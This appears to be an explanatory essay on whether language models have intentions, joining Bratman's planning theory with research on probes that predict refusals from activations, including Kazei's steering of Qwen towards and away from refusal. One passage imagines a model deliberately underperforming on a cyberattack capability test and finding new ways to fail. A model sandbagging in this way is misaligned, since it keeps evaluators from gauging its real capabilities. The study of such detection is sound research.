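Bratman objects that the traveller could satisfy the last step by wrongly believing that she intends to buy a ticket, and she would still have no way of getting to New York. She needs the intention itself, and a rule about beliefs doesn't explain why.

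Brunero's own objection concerns which attitude she should change. She usually has strong evidence that she doesn't intend to buy a ticket, so if only the rules for beliefs applied, she should nearly always conclude that she isn't going to New York. But buying the ticket instead isn't irrational, and many people would think it the more natural response.

Jay Wallace proposed that intending to do something requires only the belief that it is possible. Bratman points out that a person can consistently believe that it is possible for her to go and possible for her not to go, so this weaker belief can't explain what is wrong with intending both.

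This shows that consistent beliefs about one's own behaviour are poor evidence of planning, but not that intentions don't involve beliefs. Suppose a model needs today's price for a train ticket. If it correctly predicted that it wouldn't search the web, and so wouldn't give the right price, its beliefs would be consistent, but it would be planning badly because it should run the search.

### What a planning theorist would look for

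Bratman's alternative, the planning theory, treats an intention as a distinct attitude that controls action, persists and guides further planning. Such an attitude is useful because people often can't deliberate at the moment of action, and because long or joint projects depend on decisions made in advance. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives a similar list of roles, drawing on Bratman and the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque. One role is to provide a "screen of admissibility" for further intentions, so that adopting one plan rules out conflicting ones.

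A noncognitivist could look for these roles in the train-ticket case. Suppose a probe at the end of the prompt predicts that the model will search the web. If the state behind the prediction settles whether to search, the model should search nearly every time researchers rerun the prompt. The state should persist after an irrelevant remark but not after the user mentions that the search tool is down. It should lead the model to choose a query and to try another if the first fails. It should also suppress any tendency to give a price from memory. None of this requires the model to represent that it is going to search.

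A refusal offers fewer chances to see signs of planning, because declining in a single sentence requires no intermediate steps and is over at once. Planning theorists already have trouble with spontaneous actions in people, and Bratman responds by allowing that someone can act intentionally without having an intention. A one-line refusal that showed no sign of planning would therefore be little evidence either way about whether the model has intentions. Longer tasks are a better place to look because the model has to keep to a course over many steps.

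In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, compares two kinds of state inside language models with intentions by assessing them against five properties. He explains these properties in *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast.

| Property | What it means | Williams's example or illustration |
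|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state works to change the world, not to describe it | Intending to put beer in the fridge, as against believing that there is beer in it |
| Distality | The action can be close or far off in time | Clicking one's fingers now, or retiring in one's sixties |
| Abstraction | The content can be detailed or sketchy | A dancer's exact movements, or getting a well-paid job |
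| Commitment | The state settles on one option and resists reconsideration | Eating the cake, after wanting both to eat it and to lose weight |
| Planning | The state prompts means and rules out conflicting intentions | A holiday next summer, which means buying tickets at some point |

One of Williams's candidates is the function vector, a pattern of activation that makes a model perform a general task, such as giving the opposite of a word. The other is the output feature, which promotes a particular word, such as a rhyme for the end of a line that the model hasn't started writing. Williams finds a fairly strong case for distality and abstraction in both, and for planning in the output features. The evidence on directive function is more complicated, and the resemblance to intention is weakest on commitment.

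Williams's reason is that several possible rhymes are active at the same time, and all of them seem to influence what the model writes. Because the model picks words partly by chance, one run may end in "rabbit" and another in "habit". He concludes that these states bias the model towards an outcome without committing it to one, though he allows that some other state might commit it.

This is good evidence against commitment in those states, but weaker evidence against intention. People sometimes pursue two goals they know they can't both achieve, hoping to achieve one. Bratman says they intend only to try to achieve each. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a rival view on which they intend both and the demand for consistency has exceptions. On that view, competing rhymes would not show that a model lacked intentions.

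A probe's score doesn't measure commitment either. In the address example, the probe gave a probability of 0.93 that the model would decline. The model might decline this prompt on 93 runs out of 100, or it might decline every time on 93 out of 100 similar prompts and never on the other seven. The prompt settles what the model will do only in the second case, and researchers can tell the two cases apart by running the same prompt many times.

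Williams's doubts about directive function are also relevant to probes. A model produces no words while it processes the prompt, so a state that would later direct its output may at that stage only describe the text so far. This worry is less serious at the prompt's last position, where the model computes its first word.

A second doubt is whether the state has the function of directing output or merely has that effect. Pumping blood is a heart's function because pumping is why animals with hearts survived. Training that only rewards a model for predicting other people's text may not give its internal states the function of directing output, though training on text the model generates itself might. If this sense of function is what matters, the activations alone can't settle the question, because the answer depends partly on how the model acquired them.

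Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask more broadly whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide the question into whether models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that models meet key conditions of each main philosophical theory of representation, whether it defines representation by information, causes, structure or biological-style function. They leave open whether models have robust dispositions to act.

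Cognitivism affects how strongly this result supports the claim that models have intentions. If an intention is a kind of belief, evidence that models represent things partly supports that claim. If it isn't, the claim depends almost entirely on whether models have dispositions to act, which Goldstein and Levinstein leave open.

A researcher can also take a side on cognitivism unintentionally by choosing a particular method. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a procedure that lists the typical functions of beliefs, desires and intentions, and classifies an internal state if it fits exactly one of the lists. If strong cognitivism is true, an intention could fit both the belief list and the intention list, and the procedure would classify it as neither.

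### Which findings depend on cognitivism

Some questions about a probe matter whichever theory is correct. One is whether the probe detects a result the model has worked out or only the topic of the request. Another is whether the state it detects helps to produce the refusal. Even Grice's theory needs a state of willing that does this. A third is whether the state is directed at declining or at something else, such as keeping the answer short, with declining only a foreseen effect.

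Brunero defends the very weak requirement that someone who intends to do something doesn't believe she certainly won't do it, because a person can hardly settle on an option she has already ruled out, or make plans towards it. Anscombe's prisoner is meant to be an exception, but almost every other theorist could accept the requirement. So if researchers found that a model firmly represented that it was going to answer, this would be evidence against an intention to decline on nearly every theory.

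Whether the model believes that it will decline matters mainly to cognitivists, strong or weak. For a noncognitivist, this belief is only self-knowledge, which the model may have inferred from a decision located elsewhere. If the model lacks the belief, a noncognitivist can say that, like the cyclist, it intends to act without believing that it will, but a cognitivist has to say that it has no intention to decline.

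The grounds of the belief also matter most to strong cognitivists, who need them, or something like them, to distinguish an intention from a forecast. A planning theorist distinguishes the two by what the state does, and can treat the model's reasons for forming the intention as a separate question.

Because the bookstore case is hard to explain away, an evaluator shouldn't conclude that a model has no intention just because it seems to have no belief about what it will do. Suppose she suspects a model of holding back its skill in a test of whether it can carry out cyberattacks. If she finds a state that keeps the model failing when she rewords the task, and leads it to find new ways to fail when she blocks the old ones, she has reason to worry whether or not the model also believes it will fail.

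## Training a probe on upcoming behaviour and reading its score

An evaluator has to find an internal state before they can tell whether it keeps a model declining a request or failing a test. Researchers usually look for such a state by training a probe. Each step, from collecting the prompts to testing the finished probe, involves a choice that can change the probe's score or what the score means.

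### Prompts, responses and labels

In their main experiments, Ashok and May tried to predict how Llama 3.1-8B would answer classification questions. They used 27 datasets, including multiple-choice exams, product reviews to sort into positive and negative, and news articles to sort by topic. They asked the model to write an explanation before each answer. For example, when asked whether osteoclasts deposit or resorb bone, Llama first explains that they break down bone tissue and then answers B. The probe has to predict that answer before Llama writes anything.

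This design usefully makes the model explain before it chooses. When a model answers immediately, a probe can succeed by detecting the first word of the reply, as happened with the stock phrase in Qwen3's refusals. Here the explanation may well begin with "Osteoclasts" whichever option the model later chooses, so detecting that word would not reveal the choice.

The choice of prompts determines what else varies with the behaviour. To study refusals, Ashok and May used WildJailbreak, a collection of malicious and harmless requests, and instructed the model to refuse the malicious ones. If the model obeys, nearly every refusal follows a malicious request, so a probe that detects only malice will predict refusals well. Similarly, if a model classifies reviews correctly, its answers match the tone of the reviews, and the probe may detect only that tone. The most informative prompts are those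 where the behaviour differs from what the prompt's content would predict, such as malicious requests that the model grants.

Researchers also have to choose a temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. If the model gives token i the score z_i, the system picks that token with a probability proportional to e^(z_i/T), where T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, the system almost always picks the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures, the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. The probe must still give both runs the same score, because it reads the activation at the prompt's last position, which is the same in both. *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) samples four answers to each prompt and assigns the score of its prompt-only probe to all four.

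This limits the probe's accuracy. If a model refuses a prompt on a fraction r of runs, a probe at this position can't be right, in the long run, on more than the larger of r and 1 − r of the runs. For a prompt that the model refuses 70% of the time, the limit is 70%. Setting the temperature to zero removes the limit, but it also hides how close the model came to doing something else. Running each prompt many times and fitting the probe to the refusal rate is better, though it takes more compute.

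The labels can introduce their own errors. Ashok and May chose behaviours that are easy to check in the response, such as whether it consists of exactly three bullet points. Vaguer behaviours need a judge to label them. *Context--Answer Metamodels* uses another language model, GPT-6 Luna, as the judge. A probe trained on such labels learns to predict the judge's verdicts, including any systematic mistakes.

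A probe's score also depends on which cases are discarded. In one experiment, Ashok and May tried to predict how confident Llama would be in its response, as measured by the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. They kept only the most confident quarter of the responses and the least confident quarter. That makes the task easier than it would be in use, where a probe would also have to classify the borderline cases.

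### Choosing the layer and position

The best layer to probe depends on the task. When Ashok and May tried layers other than the 18th, probes on early layers gave poor forecasts, while middle layers worked better on some datasets and late layers on others.

The probes' accuracy depended heavily on token position. On a reading-comprehension dataset, probes trained on tokens from the first quarter of the question did little better than guessing. Accuracy rose at later tokens and jumped near the end. The model may have been gradually forming a decision, or it may simply have been reading the question, since it can't use an answer option it hasn't reached yet. The early probes were also about as confident as the late ones, so the probability a probe outputs means little until someone has checked it against results.

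If researchers try probes at many layers and positions and report only the best score, that score may be due to luck. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which trains probes to predict whether a model will solve a problem, guards against this by tuning them on a separate validation set and running the final test once.

A probe's strong result on a single dataset can mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten probes for predicting whether a model will write a certain marker. One probe, applied just before the model's reasoning, reached an AUROC of 0.931 on the BBH benchmark, but its median across four benchmarks was 0.485, slightly worse than chance. The most consistent of the ten had a median of 0.661.

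Another difficulty with later positions is that the behaviour may already have begun. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) studies probes for responses that degenerate into loops. On a Mistral model, the probes detected 99% of these failures, but they flagged about the same share of tokens just before a loop as earlier, so they gave no clear warning. On Llama and Apertus, they warned before most loops. A probe at the last prompt token avoids this difficulty, as long as the prompt doesn't contain the start of the reply.

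### Fitting the probe and testing it

Fitting a probe is relatively easy, and Ashok and May found that fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough. Keeping the test prompts separate from the training prompts takes more care, because two prompts built from the same passage can share wording that reveals the label. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) trains a probe to identify which of nine sentences researchers have injected into a model's activations. One experiment keeps all the trials that use the same passage together in either the training set or the test set, and another draws the training and test sentences from separate pools.

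The score also depends on how common the behaviour is. Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, tested a version of Mistral-7B on 200 school mathematics problems. When the model answered directly, it solved 5.5% of them, so predicting failure every time would have been 94.5% accurate. Vera's linear probe did much the same, and its AUROC was 0.56, not clearly above the 0.5 expected from chance or from always predicting failure. When the model reasoned first, its success rate rose to 53% and the probe's AUROC to 0.65.

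### Forecasting only when confident

Ashok and May's probes did better than chance on every multiple-choice dataset, but by very different margins. They were right about Llama's eventual answer 88% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions, and much less often on medical exam questions. The researchers therefore added a rule, adapted from a method called conformal prediction, under which the probe makes a forecast only when its highest probability reaches a threshold q. They chose q by running the probe on validation prompts and taking the lowest value that satisfied

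(correct forecasts at or above q) ÷ (all forecasts at or above q) ≥ 0.9.

Suppose there are 200 validation prompts. At a threshold of 0.6, the probe makes 120 forecasts and gets 102 right, or 85%, which is too low. At 0.7, it makes 80 forecasts and gets 72 right, which is exactly 90%. If no lower threshold passes, q is 0.7. When the probe's highest probability for a new prompt is below q, the model writes its response as usual. If no threshold passes, the probe never makes a forecast.

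Ashok and May used this rule to forecast whether Llama would abstain, meaning decline to answer. Two of their datasets, KnownUnknown and SelfAware, mix answerable and unanswerable questions, and the third was WildJailbreak. The probe was confident on over 15% of the items in KnownUnknown, 44% in SelfAware and 83% in WildJailbreak. It was right on over 90% of those and made no forecast on the rest. It may have been confident more often on WildJailbreak only because malicious requests are easier to recognise than unanswerable questions.

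The paper describes the error rate as provably bounded, but the proof it cites is for a standard threshold formula that differs from the rule above. The proof also assumes that the validation and test prompts are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source. The rule above only requires 90% accuracy on the validation prompts, and a threshold can reach that by luck, particularly if few prompts exceed it. When the probes forecast whether Llama would break a required data format (JSON), their accuracy on confident cases fell as low as 84%.

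On the classification tasks, when the probe was confident, Ashok and May used its forecast in place of Llama's answer, so the model didn't have to write an explanation. This cut the computation needed by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. In a later version of the paper, they report that an early warning system built on such probes reduced jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into breaking its rules, by 91%.

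Average accuracy rose by about half a point. A perfect forecast of Llama's answers would have left accuracy unchanged, so the probe must have predicted the correct answer on some questions where Llama would have answered wrongly. The activation may have favoured the correct answer before the explanation led Llama to a wrong one, or the probe may have picked up the correct answer from the question, regardless of what Llama was going to say.

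The probes also worked on new datasets, with some loss of accuracy. Ashok and May trained and calibrated them on all but one of the datasets for a task, then tested them on the one left out. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, the probes cut computation by 68% and lost 0.4 points of accuracy. The average loss across the multiple-choice and sentiment datasets was 2.3 points. This is fairly good evidence that the probes hadn't just learned the quirks of one dataset. It doesn't show that they had found a decision, because they could have relied on clues such as a review's tone, which is as useful in one collection of reviews as in another.

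### Where the forecasts failed

Ashok and May report that their probes were less accurate when the model's output was longer. This makes sense if the explanation influences the answer, since a longer explanation gives the model more chances to change its answer. But the correlation between length and accuracy was only −0.061, on a scale from −1 to 1, so length explains very little of the variation in accuracy.

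The probe failed more clearly when they used it to forecast whether Llama would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, with accuracy near chance. They suggest that a probe can't detect information the model has no access to. Their questions had only two options, which supports this explanation, because anyone who could confidently predict that Llama would choose the wrong option would thereby know the right one.

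Forecasting that a question will be hard is less demanding, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* had more success with it. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, used long reasoning, a linear probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.64 whether the most common of five answers would be correct. A small neural network reading the same kind of activation reached 0.76. A linear probe can therefore miss information that the activations contain, so its failure doesn't show that the model hasn't settled what it will do.

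The February 2025 version of Ashok and May's paper compares the probes with chance and with probes on earlier tokens, but not with an input-only baseline, which would predict Llama's behaviour from the prompt alone. This omission is the most important gap in their experiments. The probes on earlier tokens can't replace that baseline, because they had access to only part of the question. Their poor results show that the rest of the question matters, which would be true whether the final probe detected a decision or just a topic.

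### Decoding human choices from brain scans

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes as heavily inspired by a neuroscience technique in which a classifier learns to recognise patterns in fMRI brain scans. These scans track changes in blood flow, a slow and indirect sign of nerve cell activity. In a language model, by contrast, researchers can read every activation exactly.

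*Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain* (Haynes, Sakai and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which people secretly chose whether to add or subtract two numbers, and kept their choice in mind until the numbers appeared. According to the Max Planck Society's *Revealing secret intentions in the brain* (2007), the researchers used brain activity from before the numbers appeared to identify the chosen operation with 70% accuracy. Guessing would have given 50%.

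It is reasonable to call what the experimenters decoded an intention because the participants had been asked to make a choice and hold on to it, and could have said what it was. The experimenters therefore knew, independently of the classifier, that there was an intention to look for. Someone probing a language model has no comparable assurance.

The interpretation is much less clear when the brain activity comes before the person reports having decided. In a 2008 study by Soon, Brass and colleagues, *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, people pressed a button with their left or right hand whenever they liked, and reported when they had decided. The study found that activity in the prefrontal and parietal cortex could encode the outcome up to 10 seconds before the person was aware of it. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, a review of this research, gives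 a figure of up to 7 seconds; the 10-second figure is longer because it allows for the lag in blood flow. The review puts the accuracy of such predictions at 55–60%.

An accuracy of 60% is about what one would expect if the scans revealed a slight leaning. A person who leans towards the left button may still press the right button four times in ten. The study's team, including John-Dylan Haynes, said in a statement carried by Medical Xpress (2008) that they didn't yet know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person could still reverse a choice prepared in this way.

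In a follow-up study, the same group predicted with 60% accuracy whether people would choose to add or subtract, up to 4 seconds before they were aware of having chosen. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes*, questioned whether the signal was about the coming choice at all. They suggested that the classifier might be relying on the fact that people are bad at choosing at random, so that their last choice gives some indication of their next.

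The objection was a serious one, because the previous choice alone turned out to predict the next with 62–64% accuracy, as well as the scans did. Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, replied that a classifier relying on the previous choice would have to read it extremely well. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose the previous choice predicts the next 63% of the time, and the classifier identifies the previous choice with accuracy a. Its accuracy on the next choice is then

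0.63a + 0.37(1 − a) = 0.37 + 0.26a.

To reach 60%, a would have to be about 0.88, which is far better than these scans usually allow. But an a of about 0.69 is enough to reach 55%, so the argument is weaker for the lower scores.

Soon and colleagues also directly tested the objection that the classifier was just reading the previous choice, by training it to identify that choice from the same brain activity. If the signal were left over from the previous choice, accuracy should have gone up. They found no information about the previous choice, and the original analysis did significantly better. This is a convincing answer to the objection, but it doesn't exclude a bias that develops between one choice and the next, and they accept that the brain's earlier state must influence the later one somehow.

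A language model has no leftover activity of this kind if each run starts afresh. An earlier refusal can affect a later one only through the text of the conversation, which researchers can inspect. But researchers have to vary the prompt to get different forecasts from a probe at the end of it, and an observer may then be able to predict the model's behaviour from the prompt alone. In the button experiment, every participant had the same instructions on every trial, so an observer who knew only the instructions could do no better than guess.

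### What a high score establishes

A high score on well-separated test prompts shows that the activation at that layer and position contains enough linearly available information to predict the behaviour with the measured accuracy. That is, some weighted sum of the activation's components tends to be higher when the behaviour follows, at least for prompts like those in the test. We can't tell from the score whether this information is about the model's own action or only about the prompt. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention such as steering.

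Vera defines a model's "intention" as its entire internal state before it produces output, and uses the uncertainty of the next token to measure how decided this intention is. By that definition, every model that is about to write anything has an intention, so the definition can't help anyone distinguish a decision to decline from a sign that the model will decline. It may still be useful for comparing ways of getting models to reason, and Vera doesn't claim that models think as humans do.

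A physiologist can forecast a sneeze in the way that a probe forecasts a refusal. She could record the nerves in someone's nose and learn which patterns come shortly before a sneeze. The information would be inside the person, and it might even come from the process that causes the sneeze. Her forecast would still be an "estimate of the future", and so would the person's own forecast when he feels the tickle. She might also be right far more often than the researchers who predicted button presses, although people decide to press a button and usually don't decide to sneeze.

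## Comparing the probe with an observer who sees only the input

The physiologist who forecasts sneezes can predict one earlier than a person across the table, who has to wait for the face to change. A probe may give a researcher a similar advantage over someone who has only read the prompt, or she may learn nothing from it that a careful reader of the prompt couldn't have worked out.

### Three observers

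Three observers try to predict whether the model will decline the request for a private citizen's home address. A prompt reader sees the request but knows nothing about this particular model. She might guess that it will decline, because assistants usually do. An experienced observer has also studied how this model responded to earlier prompts. If it declined 19 of the last 20 requests for an address, he will expect it to decline this one. An activation reader has a record of which activations came before refusals, and she looks at the activation that this request produces.

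Anyone who uses a probe is an activation reader. Like the teacher who overheard the rebellious student's remark, she may have excellent evidence of a decision, but she is still only predicting what the model will do. Whether the model has any view of its own future behavior is a separate question.

Researchers often compare a probe with guessing, or with always predicting the more common outcome. Both are too easy to beat because neither uses the prompt. The experienced observer is a fairer comparison, since he sees the prompt and has learned from the same past behaviour as the probe. Researchers can approximate him with an input-only baseline, which is a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the prompt. Ashok and May's experiments lack this baseline. A probe's added accuracy is its accuracy minus that of the strongest input-only baseline.

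### What an unlimited observer could work out

Call the prompt x, the activation at its last token h, and the model's behaviour B, where B is 1 if the model declines and 0 if it answers. Information theory measures uncertainty about B by its entropy, H(B). This is 1 bit when the two outcomes are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. H(B | x) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows the prompt. The information that h adds for this person is the further drop in uncertainty when they learn h as well:

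I(B; h | x) = H(B | x) − H(B | x, h).

For a given model, the prompt determines the activation, so h = f(x) for some function f. Someone who knows x and can compute f learns nothing new from h, just as someone who knows a number learns nothing new from its square. H(B | x, h) is therefore the same as H(B | x), and

I(B; h | x) = 0.

The result holds even if the model's output is sampled randomly. The random draws come after the model has computed h, so h contains no information about them.

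By similar reasoning, h can't carry more information about B than x does. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, which says that processing a signal never adds information to it. The activation doesn't seem to lose any information either. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts almost surely lead to different activations at the last token, so someone could in principle recover the prompt from the activation. If so, the prompt and the activation carry the same information about what the model will do.

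Probing may still help real observers, because the activation may be much easier for them to use than the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats a probe as an attempt to measure how much information an activation carries about some property of a text, and the text always carries at least as much. This seems to make probing pointless, but Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply in *Conditional probing* that measuring this quantity was never the purpose of probing. They are right, because the objection assumes an idealized observer who knows how the model would respond to every possible prompt and can do any calculation instantly.

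### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) formalized this idea in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. In their opening example, a spy intercepts an enemy's encrypted messages. By the ordinary measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to a spy who can't break the code. Decrypting the messages makes that information usable without adding to it by the ordinary measure.

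Their definition begins with a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use, such as all linear classifiers. H_V(B | x) is the lowest average value of −log p(B | x) that any predictor in V can achieve, where p(B | x) is the probability it gave to what actually happened. H_V(B) is the same quantity for predictors that ignore the prompt. The usable information in x about B is the difference:

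I_V(x → B) = H_V(B) − H_V(B | x).

Suppose each prompt contains two switches, each of which is on or off, and a model declines exactly when the switches differ. All four combinations are equally common. An observer who can only add up weighted features of the prompt can do no better than chance, because neither switch alone predicts whether the model will decline. For her, the prompt contains 0 bits of usable information. But if the model has compared the switches and one number in its activation records whether they differ, she can read the answer from that number, so the activation contains 1 bit of usable information for her. An observer who can compare the switches herself gets 1 bit from either the prompt or the activation.

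If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as ordinary information, and the activation again adds nothing. So a claim that a probe predicts better than an observer is incomplete unless it specifies the observer's abilities.

It is unusually hard to say what abilities an outside observer of a language model should have. Anyone with the model's weights can run a copy on the same prompt, get the same activation and apply the same probe, whereas nobody can run a copy of another person to find out what she will do. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that a system introspects only if it learns about its own states more reliably than any outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. By this standard, a probe gives its user no advantage over someone with a copy of the model, who can do the same thing with the same computation.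 Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, notes that an outside observer is hard to define precisely for a system that people can copy. He suggests giving the observer less computing power, or withholding facts such as the order of the training data.

### When the prompt doesn't determine the activation

The equation I(B; h | x) = 0 can fail when something besides the visible prompt affects the activation. For example, researchers can steer the model, which an observer could not infer from the prompt, or an operator can put instructions in a part of the prompt that the observer doesn't see.

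Private reasoning has a similar effect. If a model reasons before it answers, its activations at the end of the reasoning depend on the words it generated, which can differ from run to run. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied whether Qwen3-8B would speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. When it reasoned first, a probe could read its decision from the activations during the reasoning. In a version they had trained to decide immediately, a probe could read the decision at the end of the prompt. Someone who saw only the conversation would be at a disadvantage when the model reasons first. But if the observer can also see the reasoning, the equation holds again, with the reasoning counted as part of x.

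None of these exceptions applies to an ordinary probe at the end of a fully visible prompt, so any advantage the probe has over the observer must come from the observer's limits.

### Kazei's questions and baselines

Vladimir Kazei measured that advantage for refusals in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the study in which Qwen3-1.7B nearly always opened its refusals with the same phrase. When a small model doesn't know the answer to a question, it can decline or give a confident wrong answer. Kazei wanted to know whether the activation before the first word of the response shows which it will do, and whether it shows anything the question doesn't.

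The test set, ConfabQA, has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 concern well-known facts from before the models' knowledge cutoff, 153 concern obscure facts from before it, and 488 concern later events. Without the obscure questions, "the model will get this wrong" and "this happened after the cutoff" would be nearly the same label, and a probe could predict errors just by detecting later events. One obscure question is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen confidently names someone else.

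Qwen answered 235 questions correctly and 402 wrongly, and it declined 147. Kazei trained linear probes on its activations at the last prompt position to distinguish the refusals from the wrong answers, and compared them with four input-only baselines:

- a classifier that sees which words and pairs of words the question contains
- a classifier that sees simple counts, such as the question's length, its capitalised words and any year it mentions
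- the same classifier with the subject area added
- the same again with the question's category added, which indicates how hard it should be.

The baselines were trained on Qwen's past refusals, so they represent the experienced observer. When the task was to tell whether a question concerned an event after the cutoff, a probe was right 98.2% of the time, and a classifier that used only simple features of the text was right 95.2% of the time. An observer could nearly match the probe by noticing the year in the question.

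The probe had a larger advantage for refusals. The table compares the probe with the strongest of the four baselines and includes results from two public question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA.

| Model and questions | Always predicting the more common outcome | Strongest input-only baseline | Probe | Added accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ConfabQA | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | 7.4 |
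| Gemma 2 2B, ConfabQA | 53.6% | 67.6% | 83.9% | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ConfabQA | 91.9% | 93.6% | 95.8% | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 50% | 66.0% | 84.5% | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 50% | 64.8% | 90.2% | 25.4 |

On ConfabQA, Llama's probe has the highest accuracy but the lowest added accuracy, and that added accuracy is within the variation between different splits of the data. This is because Llama declined 97.5% of the recent-event questions that it failed to answer correctly, so an observer who always predicted a refusal would rarely be wrong. On PopQA and TriviaQA, where Kazei compared equal numbers of refusals and answers, Llama's probes did far better than the baselines. A small added accuracy can therefore mean that the model is easy to predict, rather than that its activations are uninformative.

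All of Qwen's refusals concerned events after the cutoff, so its probe might have detected recent dates. To check this, Kazei compared the refusals only with wrong answers about recent events. The added accuracy rose to 9.6 points, so the date can't explain the added accuracy.

The exact figures are uncertain, mainly because of how the answers were labelled. Qwen judged which of its own answers were refusals, and when a stricter model with web access judged them instead, the probe's lead over the word-based classifier fell from 7.7 points to 3.9. The probe also has a small unearned advantage because its score is the best of 29 layers, while the baselines' is the best of only four. A check with shuffled labels put this advantage at about 0.6 points on average.

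The main weakness is that the baselines are crude. They rely on word counts, and Kazei accepts that a better text classifier would probably score higher. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which uses probes to predict coming events in stories, uses stronger text-only baselines. They receive 3,072 numbers that a large embedding model produces to represent the meaning of a passage. Even so, the paper notes that a probe can beat these baselines without showing that the text lacks the information. The best available baseline for Kazei's probes would be another language model that had been shown hundreds of Qwen's earlier responses.

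### Added accuracy as a likelihood ratio

A probe's contribution can also be measured by how much its result should change an observer's mind. Kazei's probe flagged 122 of Qwen's 147 refusals (83%) and 33 of its 402 wrong answers (8.2%), so a flag was about ten times as common before a refusal as before a wrong answer. After a flag, an observer who knew nothing else should multiply the odds of a refusal by this number, called the likelihood ratio. But an observer who has read the question already has some of the information the flag provides, so a ratio of ten is too high for her. She needs the likelihood ratio among questions that look the same to her.

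The following example is illustrative, and the numbers are invented. Suppose 100 prompts all look alike to an experienced observer, and from long experience she gives each a 40% chance of a refusal. The model declines 40 of them and answers 60. Her best policy is to predict an answer every time, which makes her right on 60%. A probe flags 32 of the 40 refusals and 12 of the 60 answers, so it is right on 32 + 48 = 80 prompts, and its added accuracy is 20 points. The likelihood ratio for a flag is

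(32/40) ÷ (12/60) = 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

Before she sees the flag, she puts the probability of a refusal at 40%, which is odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying by 4 gives 8 to 3, or about 73%. If there is no flag, the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1/4, and the probability falls to about 14%. If the probe had detected only what she had already noticed in the prompt, the flag would have been equally common before refusals and answers within this group, so the ratio would have been 1 and she should have stayed at 40%.

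The two measures can disagree, and subtracting one accuracy from the other can hide what an activation adds. Suppose another 100 prompts look alike to the observer but only 10 lead to refusals, and the probe flags refusals and answers at the same rates as before. It flags 8 refusals and 18 answers, so it is right on 80 prompts, while she is right on 90 by always predicting an answer. The added accuracy is minus 10 points, but the likelihood ratio is still 4, and a flag still raises the chance of a refusal from 10% to about 31%.

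To fix this, Hewitt and colleagues train one classifier on the baseline's features and another on those features plus the activation, then subtract the first score from the second. This method doesn't penalize the activation for lacking information the baseline already has. If the score uses the classifiers' probabilities and doesn't just count correct guesses, it can also capture a change like the one from 10% to 31%.

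Access to a model's activations can improve prediction only modestly. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tries to predict a language model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. Adding activations to a predictor that combined the other available evidence raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. The gain may be real, but its 95% interval, −0.001 to 0.137, just includes zero.

### Steering Qwen towards and away from refusal

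An observer could learn something from Kazei's probe about what Qwen would do that the baselines couldn't extract from the question. To find out what the probe had detected, Kazei steered Qwen along the direction in the activations that best separated refusals from wrong answers. Kazei applied the steering only once, at the last prompt position after the final layer, so it could change the first word of the reply but not the rest of what Qwen had computed from the prompt.

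Kazei first pushed Qwen's activations towards refusal on 30 questions about recent events that Qwen normally got wrong. With a push nearly as large as the activation, 97% of the replies opened with a word typical of Qwen's refusals, usually "As", but only 30% were refusals. In one case, Qwen had named the wrong director for the film *Emilia Pérez*. After the push, it began "As of 2024" and named a different wrong director.

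A control experiment left the activations unchanged and instead forced the first word of the response. Forcing "As" produced refusals on 11 of the 30 questions (37%), and forcing "No" produced them on 27%. With so few questions, these rates are indistinguishable from the 30% produced by steering the activations towards refusal. The steering therefore seems to have had no effect beyond setting the first word.

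The push away from refusal had a stronger effect. Kazei applied it to 30 questions that Qwen normally declined. A push about a third as large as the activation cut refusals to 40%, and one slightly larger than the activation cut them to 17%, mostly replacing them with wrong answers. Random directions of the smaller size changed almost nothing, so disturbing the activation was not enough to explain the effect, and the direction mattered. A push away from refusal left at least 93% of answers correct on questions that Qwen normally got right. Even the largest push towards refusal left about half of those answers correct, with the right answer following an opening such as "As of".

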